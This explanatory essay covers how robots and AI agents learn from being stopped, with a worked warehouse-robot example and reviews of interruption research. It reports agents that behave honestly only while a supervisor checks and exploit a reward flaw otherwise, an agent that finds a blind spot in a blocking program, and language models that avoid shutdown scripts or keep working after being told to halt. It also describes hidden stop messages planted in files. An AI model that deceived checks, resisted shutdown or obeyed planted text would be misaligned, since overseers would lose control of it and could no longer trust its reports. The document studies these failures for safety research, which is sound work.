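Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has "designed a correct reward function". Their proofs do not depend on this premise, since Q-learning converges on the best policy for whatever reward function it has, but the premise makes that result desirable. If the reward function is right, the robot has nothing to learn about its goal from being stopped, and learning from stops could only introduce a bias like the one from the rain. The owner may still need the button, because a robot can head for an unfamiliar cliff while it is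 learning.

If the reward function is wrong, the same property keeps interruptions from correcting what the agent learns. The warehouse robot earns its reward even for broken goods, so as it learns, its estimate of the rough outdoor route's value will approach what it would have been if the owner had never objected.

The robot still learns during an interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the aim as learning the dynamics of the environment without learning the pattern of interruptions. In the two-state example, a forced *b* teaches the agent what *b* earns in state 2. If the warehouse owner steers the robot along a smoother path, the robot learns where that path leads and how long it takes, and it would adopt the path if it earned more reward there. But suppose the smooth path delivers a box on the third step and the rough path delivers it on the second. With a discount of 0.9, the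 smooth path is worth 0.81 and the rough one 0.9, so the robot goes back to the rough one. The owner chose the smooth path to keep the goods intact, which the reward function does not count.

Langlois and Everitt tested how different algorithms behave when the reward function is faulty. Their agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either case. When the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

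| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would try to exploit it |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Behaves honestly | Exploits the flaw |

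Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept attempting the exploit however often the supervisor stopped them. Ordinary Sarsa responded to the stops only by moving to the task that nobody checked. The evolution strategy learned to look honest whenever the supervisor was checking, and it earned the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer. This is an advantage over an agent that learns to hide its errors, but only if the overseer works out why the same stop keeps recurring and corrects the function. Until then, someone has to catch every attempt, because the agent will exploit the flaw the first time nobody stops it.

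## Repeated errors after a restart

In Langlois and Everitt's tests, Q-learning kept attempting the same exploit however often the supervisor stopped it. The harm from these repeated attempts depends on how many the supervisor misses, and the warehouse example is simple enough that this harm can be calculated.

### A hundred days on a harmful route

Suppose every completed trip on the rough outdoor route breaks goods and costs the owner 20. The robot can attempt the route once a day for 100 days. Each time, the owner has a 90% chance of pressing stop before any damage occurs, and restarts the robot the next morning without changing anything in it.

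If the robot learns nothing from stops, it makes 100 attempts. The owner stops about 90 of them, and the other 10 or so do 20 units of harm each, about 200 in total.

Now suppose the robot updates its beliefs after every attempt, using the same figures as in the off-switch game, where one stop raised the probability of a bad route from 30% to 79%. Over many days it is easier to work with odds. The robot starts with odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, that the route is bad. It expects the owner to stop 90% of trips on a bad route and 10% on a good one, so each stop multiplies the odds by 9, and each trip that the owner lets through divides them by 9. If b is the robot's probability that the route is bad, an attempt under the owner's supervision is worth

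0.9 × 10 × (1 − b) − 0.1 × 20 × b = 9 − 11b.

This is positive as long as b is below 9/11 (odds of 4.5). One stop raises the odds to about 3.9, so the robot tries again the next day. A second raises them to about 35, and it stays away. An attempt that the owner misses cancels one stop, so the robot gives up as soon as stops outnumber misses by two.

Each attempt raises the lead of stops over misses by one with probability 0.9 and lowers it by one with probability 0.1, an average gain of 0.8. Reaching a lead of two therefore takes 2/0.8 = 2.5 attempts on average. The owner misses one attempt in ten on average, so the expected harm is 2.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 5 units, compared with 200 for the robot that ignores stops. In 81% of cases the owner catches the first two attempts and the robot does no harm.

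The robot in this calculation decides day by day and ignores what it might learn from another attempt. A robot that looked further ahead would probably try again after two stops, because even a small chance of gaining 9 a day for months could justify another attempt. The calculation also assumes that the robot knows the owner's error rates, recognises the route each day, and learns about the breakages only from the owner. Finally, it assumes that the owner judges each trip afresh. If a single misunderstanding lay behind every stop, the robot would learn nothing from the tenth stop that it had not learned from the first.

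Learning from stops can also make the robot abandon a harmless route. The owner stops one trip in ten on such a route by mistake, and the robot gives up if stops ever outnumber completed trips by two. The chance of this is (0.1/0.9)², or 1 in 81. Giving up loses about 9 units a day from then on, so the average loss on a harmless route is about 11 units over the 100 days. Since the robot starts out 30% sure that the route is bad, learning gains 0.3 × 195, or about 59 units, on average and loses 0.7 × 11, or about 8.

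The result depends most heavily on the robot being unable to bypass the owner. Once the owner has let a single trip through, the robot would prefer to go without asking, as in the off-switch game. If it could, then an owner's failure to stop it on the first day would lead to 99 unsupervised trips along a harmful route. This raises the expected harm from 5 units to about 221, slightly more than the harm done by a robot that learns nothing from stops but stays under supervision.

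### Robots that learn from a takeover

In robotics, preventing repeated errors saves operators' time. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic. Once a second, the screen showed where the car would go over the next ten steps if it kept to its current action. If the forecast showed a crash, the supervisor could take over with a gamepad.

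The system learned from each takeover by copying the supervisor's action and recording that it was better than the one the car had chosen. It recorded the same preference for the next four situations in the forecast, assuming the supervisor would have objected there too. Cai and colleagues point out that a car tends to repeat a mistake over the next few moments, and that methods which correct only the current moment leave the supervisor to correct it again each time.

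After 10,000 steps of training, the car reached its destination without help in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for PVP, the best earlier method tested. People controlled the car for 29% of training steps, compared with 49% under PVP. But PVP also learns from takeovers, so these figures compare two ways of learning from takeovers.

Cai and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered by removing them, using a trained driving policy in place of the human supervisor. The complete method succeeded in 81% of drives. When they replaced the car's rejected action in the records with a random one, which hid what the supervisor had objected to, success fell to 38%. When they did the same to the supervisor's action, it fell to 45%. The rejected action and the supervisor's action were about equally useful for training, and the car did well only when the records included both.

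In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used takeovers to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in the real world. Their method gives a value of +1 to the action the supervisor chooses and −1 to the action the supervisor overrides. It then passes these values back to earlier situations, much as Q-learning does, and uses no other reward. About seven minutes of human supervision was enough for each task.

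Peng and colleagues compared this with a robot that copied a similar amount of human driving. In a corridor, the delivery robot stopped for a person who suddenly stepped in front of it in all 20 trials, and the copying robot did so in 12. The four-legged robot followed a person round a sharp turn in all 20 trials, although nobody had made such a turn during training, and the copying robot failed every time. They attribute the difference to the situations each robot had learned from. People who drive a robot well rarely get it into trouble, so a robot that copies them does not learn how to get out of it. A supervisor who steps in when the robot goes wrong provides examples of how to recover.

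### Blocking an action and learning from the block

The ideal experiment for measuring what a robot loses by ignoring stops would stop two identical robots equally often and let only one learn from the stops. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close. Its robot arm starts with a fixed policy copied from 20 demonstrations and learns adjustments to it while an operator watches. When the operator takes over, the system copies the operator's movements and slightly reduces the reward for the three preceding actions. The penalty is 0.05 for the most recent action, then 0.03 and 0.018 for the two before it, while completing the task earns 10.

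They tested the two signals separately on a simple task, inserting a peg into a hole:

| Version | Success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| No penalty for the actions before a takeover | 92% | Still learning at the 30-minute limit |
| No copying of the operator's movements | 20% | Still learning at the 30-minute limit |

Even a very small penalty for provoking a takeover made the robot's errors less persistent. Without it, the operator had to keep stepping in throughout training. The robot still learned much more from the operator's movements than from the penalty.

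Iavorskaia and colleagues also tested a version with neither signal, in which takeovers did little more than keep the robot out of trouble. The robot succeeded in 24% of trials on the same task and in none on two harder tasks with a cable, where the complete method succeeded in 88% and 100%. This version also lacked a feature that makes the robot start out exactly like its fixed policy, but removing that feature alone only doubled the training time. The robot still kept the operator's movements in its records and could receive the reward for finishing the task, so this was not a pure case of interruption.

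An operator who takes over demonstrates what they think is a better action, but the demonstration may not be very good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that people's corrections of a simulated robot were often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

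Their method therefore uses only interventions as its reward signal. The action that led to the intervention gets −1 and every other action gets 0. In their experiments, it performed two to three times as well on average as the best methods that imitate corrections, and the gap was wider when the corrections were poor. The method assumes that people are more likely to step in when the robot is doing badly, which is also what made a stop informative in the off-switch game.

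*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also penalises the action before a takeover. The paper compares its method with HIL-SERL, which learns from an operator's corrections but does not explicitly use the fact that the operator stepped in. In four simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene and a trained policy supplied the corrections. After an unexpected disturbance, the new method recovered in about 80% of trials, which Zhang and colleagues report as 43% better than HIL-SERL. Some of that gain may come from other parts of the method, such as a preference for actions whose bad outcomes are mild.

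Zhang and colleagues also noticed that robots in training often returned to bad situations even after repeated corrections. They blame this on several causes, including the tendency of the robots' learning algorithms to overestimate how well an action will turn out. Real robots learn more slowly than the warehouse robot that gives up after 2.5 attempts, which has an exact model of its owner and only one route to consider.

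### Learning from bare stops

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment most similar to the warehouse. In its driving game, a car earns reward for overtaking, and a passenger can end the ride at any time. The passenger dislikes it when the car collects coins, and each coin makes the passenger more likely to end the ride. The car is told only that the ride is over, without a reason or a better alternative.

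Their method estimates a hidden cost for each action from both when rides end and when they continue, since a passenger who stays is evidence that the car has done nothing too annoying. They compared it with a standard learner that had no model of the passenger and with one that lost a fixed amount of reward whenever a ride ended. They then repeated the test with an imitation of human passengers, based on 512 stops by five people who watched recordings and stopped the car when they felt "continual discomfort".

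| Learner | Score when the passenger dislikes coins | Score with imitated human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty when a ride ends | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Estimated hidden costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |

The difference between 7.4 and 8.3 is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, but the standard learner did clearly worse in both tests. These scores measure the reward for driving, so a high score means the car got more done before the passenger lost patience. They do not count repeated errors, but they suggest that a system can learn something useful from bare stops if it has a suitable model of the person.

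None of these systems could resist its operator. The robot arms had no way to disable the controls, and the car could not lock the passenger in. A system that loses reward when someone stops it can earn more reward either by making fewer errors or by preventing stops. The experiments are good evidence that learning from interventions reduces errors in machines that cannot prevent those interventions, but they do not show that a machine able to avoid its operator would learn to make fewer errors rather than to prevent stops.

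### When learning is not enough

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a system learns from being blocked but still needs to be blocked. The researchers watched agents learn to play Atari games and blocked any move they had defined as a catastrophe, such as letting the paddle in Pong get too close to the bottom of the screen. The agent also lost reward for each blocked move. After about four and a half hours, a program that had learned to imitate the researchers' decisions took over the blocking. They also trained comparison agents that received the same kind of penalty but were never blocked.

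The penalty alone made catastrophes much rarer, but the agents never stopped causing them. With blocking, the Pong agent caused none, although it still attempted a catastrophe in about 1% of games after mastering the game. This seems to happen because neural networks can forget. Once the agent had avoided the bottom of the screen for a while, it had no recent examples of what happened there, and training on other situations overwrote what it had learned. Its probability of making the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. When Saunders and colleagues turned off learning and had the agent always pick the move it rated highest, the attempts stopped.

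An agent that keeps learning may therefore still need a working stop long after it has learned from an earlier one. Unlike a warehouse robot that ignores stops, the Pong agent learns that a move is bad and then forgets it. In both cases, the supervisor has to be there to stop the next attempt.

### The supervisor's workload

Over the 100 days, the owner of a robot that learns nothing from being stopped has to press the button about 90 times for the same reason, unless an engineer changes the reward function. With a robot that learns from being stopped, two or three presses are enough. The time spent watching the robot can be a much greater burden than pressing the button.

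Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person must watch an agent before a program can take over. They multiplied the number of seconds per observation by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the program needs to learn from. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The agent was a beginner and attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. The time grows as an agent improves, because it attempts catastrophes less often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same amount of data would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a more complicated game would need at least a year.

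One response is to automate most interventions. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including folding a towel and plugging in a USB connector. A scheduling program switches control between the robot's own policy and two automated helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a planned sequence of movements and grips. The policy also learns from what the helpers do. The trained policy succeeded in about 90% of trials, compared with 84% under HIL-SERL, and people controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps instead of 54%.

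The robot still needed about as much correction. People and helpers together controlled the arm for 56% of the steps, about the same share as human operators did under HIL-SERL. The scheduling program handed back control as the robot improved, and on a task that involved moving a ring, the share of time under the robot's own policy rose from 36% to 91%. But people had to design the helpers, and without the one that follows a plan, the robot failed completely on both tasks used to test its removal. Lin and colleagues also kept a human override outside the system for cases that the helpers could not handle safely.

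### When attention lapses

The 200 units of harm in the warehouse assume that the owner is as alert on the hundredth day as on the first. Suppose the owner gets bored after ten days and from then on catches only half of the attempts. The robot that ignores stops then does

10 × 0.1 × 20 + 90 × 0.5 × 20 = 920

units of harm. The robot that updates has a 99.9% chance of having given up the route by then, so the owner's boredom hardly matters. With that robot, the owner has to be alert mainly at the beginning.

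If the owner is inattentive from the start, the robot that updates also does badly, because it takes every miss as a sign of approval. If the owner catches half of the attempts but the robot still believes the figure is 90%, it will make about 28 attempts on average over the 100 days and do about 280 units of harm. The robot that ignores stops does 1,000, so learning still helps, but far less than it did with an alert owner. If the owner catches fewer than half, misses tend to outnumber stops, and the robot becomes increasingly confident that a harmful route is good. At 40%, it has a more than 50% chance of never abandoning the route.

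Several of the methods above share this weakness to some degree. Peng and colleagues regard actions that nobody stopped as acceptable to the supervisor, and Tennenholtz and colleagues count every moment without a stop as evidence. Both assumptions are reasonable if the supervisor is paying attention. A system could guard against lapses in attention by estimating the probability that the supervisor is watching, but that would require a more detailed model of the supervisor.

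Zhang and colleagues found that even people watching for failures were inconsistent about when to step in. One operator's choices for the same video were sometimes more than three seconds apart. They did not measure what happens over a long shift. *Trial without Error* gives an example of how a supervisor's mistakes can lead to failures. In the game Road Runner, the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and a blocking program was supposed to prevent this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that the program failed to react when the agent waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. It found this by trying many ways of dying and keeping the one that worked, without any intent to deceive. Saunders and colleagues then found errors in their own labels for the 20,000 frames used to train the program. They spent 20 minutes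 correcting the labels and retrained the program, which cut the agent's death rate by a factor of 20.

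## What a bare stop says, and what a stated reason adds

On each trip, a robot with a stop button observes either a press or no press, so it can learn at most one bit per trip. A bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. A robot that is 30% sure its route is bad has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the route. If its owner stops 90% of bad trips and 10% of good ones, one supervised trip removes 0.46 bits of that uncertainty on average, or about half. An interruption design discards this information on every trip.

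The robot learns a lot from the button press only because the question is so narrow. Suppose it also has to work out what is wrong with the route. The problem might be the rough ground, the distance, the noise, the time of day or the load, and the robot considers all five equally likely. If any of them would have led the owner to press stop, a bare stop (one given without a reason or a better alternative) leaves all five equally likely. A short sentence from the owner could tell the robot which one it is.

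### A stop as a choice between two paths

To learn from a stop, a robot needs a rule that connects the stop to possible reward functions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one rule for many kinds of human behaviour. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume the person tends to choose options that score well under the reward function the robot ought to have. The designer has to specify what the options were and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour.

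With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. If they do nothing, the robot completes the trajectory it had planned, meaning its whole sequence of positions and actions. If they press, the robot follows the same trajectory up to that moment and then stays where it is for the rest of the time. The likelihood of a stop is

P(stop) = exp(β·r(halted)) / [exp(β·r(halted)) + exp(β·r(continued))],

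where r(halted) and r(continued) are the rewards for the two trajectories. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If halting is worth 0, this is the rule that the noisily rational human follows in the off-switch game, except that a high β now means few mistakes instead of many.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A stop is therefore evidence that standing still was better than carrying on, but it doesn't indicate what the owner would have liked the robot to do instead. Pushing a robot's arm to one side is more informative, because the person chose that direction over many others.

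Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer can easily be wrong about unlisted options. In the model, the owner presses stop after comparing the rest of the trip with standing still and judging standing still better. Real owners may press late, or for reasons unrelated to the trip.

### How much a stop rules out

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to compare stops with three other kinds of feedback. The teacher shows the robot what to do in a demonstration, says which of two trajectories is better in a comparison, and improves on the robot's own trajectory in a correction. As in Milli and colleagues' study of obedience, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot has to find the weights. The teacher never makes a mistake, so each piece of feedback rules out every set of weights that contradicts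 it.

Suppose the warehouse robot stands at the door, about to cross four stretches of rough ground to deliver one box. If standing at the door is worth nothing, a stop implies that

(value of a box) − 4 × (cost of a rough stretch) ≤ 0,

so each stretch costs at least a quarter of what a box is worth. The robot can infer nothing from this about the cost of using the stairs, because the stairs were not part of the trip. Larian and colleagues prove this in general. A stop yields one constraint on the weights, and the constraint involves only features of the trajectory that the person stopped. A comparison between the rough route and the stairs would involve both.

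They measured how many sets of weights remained possible after five pieces of feedback in a small grid with two features. Demonstrations left the fewest, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A demonstration rules out many sets because it shows, at every step, that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative. The order was the same for every amount of feedback from one piece to twenty. By twenty, comparisons left almost as few sets as demonstrations, but extra stops had ruled out little more since early on because they mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown.

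With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest possibilities, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. The proofs show only that comparisons leave fewer possibilities than each of the others, and only if some comparison adds information the other kind lacks. The order of the other three comes from the one small grid. The definition of stop feedback also counts only presses, so a robot that treats an uninterrupted trip as evidence of approval, as in the off-switch game, would learn more.

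When the teacher drew feedback at random from a set of 50 mazes containing lava, robots that learned from stops did better in new mazes than robots that learned from comparisons. The penalty was 8 for touching lava, 2 for standing next to it, and only 0.05 for each step. Most stops came just before the robot entered the lava, where the penalty was largest, whereas two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. So a stop can be more useful than a comparison if the robot most needs to learn about danger and the person stops it at the right moment.

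Choosing the feedback carefully removed most of this advantage. Larian and colleagues also tested an algorithm that chooses which mazes to teach in and what feedback to give. It needed an average of 12 lava mazes to teach with stops, 7.5 with comparisons, 6.9 with corrections and 5.5 with demonstrations.

### When people press stop

The simulated teacher in the lava mazes pressed stop just before the harm. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when real people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and the researchers recorded about 200,000 steps. They had separately trained a near-expert policy for each task, which let them estimate how good each of the robot's actions was and how close the robot was to finishing.

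The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good, relative to the best available action, as its actions at other times. But in the steps before a takeover, unlike at other times, the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal. People seemed to react to this lack of progress rather than to one bad action.

The researchers then tried to predict takeovers in data they had set aside:

| Basis for the prediction | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers predicted |
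|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at the actual rate of takeovers | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Recent progress was the best predictor of takeovers, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms, so individual takeovers remained hard to predict. The study describes participants as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions. The tasks also involved picking up and placing objects, with no hazard like lava, and people may well react faster to an obvious danger.

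Late stops mislead a robot that assumes people judge what it is about to do. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a wrong turn, spends ten minutes stuck behind a pallet, and is sensibly backing out when the owner loses patience and presses stop. Under the choice model, the robot would infer that the owner preferred standing still to backing out. It would then rate backing out lower and might learn nothing about the wrong turn.

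The same applies to learning methods that penalise the last action before a takeover. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods, one that used such a penalty failed to learn within the time allowed. This is only weak evidence that misplaced blame caused the failure, because a method without the penalty also failed.

A designer can allow for delay by making the likelihood of a stop depend on the last several steps. The robot then spreads the blame over all of them. This is more accurate than blaming only the last step, but if just one of ten steps was wrong, the robot still has to find out which.

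### Why people press stop

Even a perfectly timed stop can mislead a robot about its cause, as the warehouse owner's stops for rain show.

Suppose the outdoor route is good and each completed trip is worth 10. It rains on half of the days, and the owner stops the robot only on those days. The robot does not account for rain. As before, it assumes that the owner stops 90% of trips on a bad route and 10% on a good one, and it gives up once stops outnumber completed trips by two.

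The lead of stops over completed trips now rises or falls by one each day with equal probability. It has about an 84% chance of reaching two within 100 days, and slightly more than a 50% chance of doing so within the first eight. On average, the robot makes 28 attempts and misses 36 dry days on which it could have delivered a box, losing about 360 units of value. If the owner also stopped one dry trip in ten by mistake, the robot would have about a 96% chance of giving up.

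On average, this robot does worse than one that learns nothing from stops. Learning does help if the route is harmful. Over 100 days, half of them rainy, this robot does about 2 units of harm on such a route, while one that doesn't learn from stops does about 100. But the robot initially put the chance of a harmful route at only 30%. If that is correct, misreading the stops gains about 29 units on average from harmful routes and loses about 251 from good ones.

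The designer could instead tell the robot how often it rains. The likelihood of a stop then has to cover both causes. On a bad route it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95,

and on a good one it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

A stop now multiplies the odds that the route is bad by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, instead of 9. A completed trip still divides them by 9. At the start, the robot abandons the route only after five stops in a row, and each trip it completes raises that number by four. Its chance of abandoning the good route falls to about 4%.

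This seems to solve most of the problem without anyone stating a reason, but the robot has to know how common rain is. If it believes half of all days are rainy, but a wet season brings rain on four days out of five, it has about an 80% chance of abandoning the good route within 100 days. A rain sensor would prevent this, as would an owner who says "it's raining".

People also stop other kinds of AI system for various reasons. A programmer may interrupt a coding agent because it is editing the wrong file, because they have changed their mind, or because the workday is over. An agent that learns from bare stops would need to know how often each reason applies, and the proportions may differ between users and change over time.

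### How a reason changes the calculation

If the owner says why they stopped the robot, the robot no longer has to average over the possible causes. It can use the likelihood that applies to the cause the owner named. In the warehouse, where the robot starts with a 30% probability that the route is bad, the three possible messages have these effects:

| What the robot receives | Likelihood on a bad route | Likelihood on a good route | Probability that the route is bad, afterwards |
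|---|---|---|---|
| A bare stop | 0.95 | 0.55 | 43% |
| A stop because of rain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30% |
| A stop because the goods are breaking | 0.45 | 0.05 | 79% |

Rain is equally common on good and bad routes, so a stop for rain doesn't change the robot's belief about the route. After a stop for breakage, the robot updates as much as it did when there were no rain stops. On average, the robot learns 0.13 bits per trip with bare stops and 0.23 bits with stated reasons. The second figure is half of the original 0.46 because the robot learns nothing about the route on rainy days.

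Over 100 days, the three ways of reading a stop compare as follows. The last column assumes that 30% of routes really are bad.

| How the robot reads stops | Chance of giving up a good route | Harm on a bad route | Average gain over ignoring stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stop means disapproval | 84% | 2 | −222 |
| Half of all days bring a rain stop | 4% | 7 | +16 |
| The owner states the reason | 0% | 5 | +29 |

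The result that the robot gives up no good routes depends on the owner never stopping a dry trip on one. If the owner stopped one in ten of those trips and blamed breakage, the robot would give up about 1% of good routes.

People also sometimes give the wrong reason. If the owner confused the two reasons one time in five, a complaint about breakage would multiply the odds of a bad route by about 3.3 instead of 9, which is still nearly twice the factor for a bare stop. A robot that took every stated reason at face value would react too strongly, so its model of people has to cover what they say as well as when they press stop.

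A reason can also tell the robot which feature of the trip was at fault. After being told "the rough ground is breaking the goods", the robot has reason to avoid untried rough routes and to keep using smooth outdoor ones. It could eventually work this out from bare stops by trying routes with different combinations of features, but some of those trips would break more goods.

To use what a person says, a robot has to consider more than the literal meaning. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moved again would be obeying, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to do nothing. The robot should therefore infer that the person wants it to carry on by another route. It can infer this by treating the instruction as a choice from all the things the person could have said.

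When people can choose between several kinds of feedback, their choice is evidence of what they want, and so is the feedback they decide not to give. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a meta-choice. They tested the idea in a grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was best. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became surer that lava was bad than a robot that considered only the shutdown. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

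By the same logic, a robot can infer more from a bare stop if the owner could easily have given a reason or steered it elsewhere. But this holds only if people choose their feedback with some care. When the simulated person chose between the switch and a correction at random, a robot that assumed careful choices formed badly wrong beliefs and did much worse. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption of careful choice for people who choose poorly. An owner who sees a box about to fall will press whatever is closest, so the robot should infer little from the lack of a reason or correction.

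Giving a reason takes time, but the robot can halt without one, so the owner can stop it first and explain afterwards.

### Reasons and compliance in language models

Language models can read a stated reason without a special input channel. Researchers have mostly studied whether the wording of a stop command affects compliance, rather than whether it changes how a model behaves afterwards.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept answering questions in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the instruction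 said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure. The model counted as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which let the shutdown happen. Trying to save its answers first counted as a failure.

| What the instructions said | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
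|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |

The last two sets of instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. The researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which of two instructions mattered more. In a comment on the post, a critic argued that the models may still have seen shutdown as an obstacle to their task but given more weight to an explicit order. Either explanation would account for the effect of clearer instructions.

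The experiment is good evidence that models comply when they know which instruction has priority and what complying involves, but it did not separately test the effect of giving a reason. Thorstad reads the last result as showing that resistance also disappeared when the models learned the reason for the shutdown. But compliance had already reached 100% before the researchers added the message about replacement, so the message could not have raised it. They added it to give the models a stronger motive to resist.

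The models also had to guess what kind of message they had received. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after a warning, but Gemini's reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. Like the warehouse robot, a model in this position needs to know why the signal came before it can interpret it.

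Biyani and colleagues tested newer models with six stop messages. One was simply a request to stop now. The others mentioned an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget.

The message that the task was cancelled and nobody would use the model's changes produced the least non-compliance in all three sets of tasks, which makes sense because it leaves the model no reason to finish. On recorded conversations with software developers, the plain request had the highest rate of non-compliance, at 2.7%, compared with 0.3% for the cancellation message. On one set of programming tasks, however, the budget warning had the highest rate, and on another the scheduled shutdown and the production failure had the highest rates.

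A reason can even make a model less likely to stop. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 responded to the budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", treating the reason as a deadline even though the message said to terminate immediately. In an earlier version of the tests, where models could not check whether a message was genuine, they failed to comply with the budget warning in 20.6% of runs on one set of tasks and 31.1% on another, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for the overseer's halt, which gave no reason beyond an emergency. The messages also differ in source and wording, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a reason. They do suggest that a good explanation should give the model nothing to gain by hurrying.

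It also matters whether a model can tell that a message comes from its overseer. When Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's message in files and query results that the models read while working, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, although no operator had asked it to. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped for a hidden message, but when it had no way to verify messages, it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones on the same tasks. A model that learned from such messages could pick up false lessons from anyone able to edit a file it reads.

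None of these experiments measured what a model does after a restart, because each run ended with the model's response to the shutdown or soon after. A model that stopped promptly might still make the same mistake in its next session. A reason can affect later work only if something preserves it, such as the conversation, a file of notes or further training.

The six messages would also have been poor material for such a test because none of them criticised the model's work. A model could learn from a message like "you are deleting the wrong files", but the message might also make it less willing to halt at once, because it may decide to restore the files first. To measure both effects, researchers could stop agents for the same error with and without a reason, restart them on similar tasks with the message still available, and count how often each group repeats the error.

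## Learning from stops without a motive to prevent or provoke them

If a stop changes what a robot does later, the robot has an incentive to influence whether anyone stops it. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 for each box it delivers, broken or not, and 6 for sorting indoors instead. To teach it from stops, the designer deducts 5 for each one. The owner stops 90% of trips on the harmful route, so a trip is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, and sorting earns more. But if the robot can leave by a back door that the owner cannot see, and loses only 1 for the extra time, the trip is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The robot then learns to use the back door instead of learning to protect the goods, as the designer wanted.

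Rewarding stops causes the opposite problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* illustrates both problems with a maze like the one Leike and colleagues used, where a button disables the interruptions. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse shutdown requests, its best plan is to detour to the button. If the designer instead rewards it for accepting requests, its best plan is to go back to the tile that triggers them.

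A robot can learn to provoke takeovers without planning ahead. Teegavarapu and colleagues give their robot a bonus for the actions an operator takes during a takeover, so that it will try those actions itself. But algorithms like Q-learning pass value back from each situation to the one before it. With a bonus of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the mistake that led to the takeover would get a credit of 0.9, and the robot would learn to repeat it. The researchers avoid this by keeping two estimates of value, one with bonuses and one without. The first guides the robot's choices, but it includes only the current step's bonus and takes the value of later steps from the second. The mistake therefore gets no credit from the bonus that follows it.

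### The wristband robot

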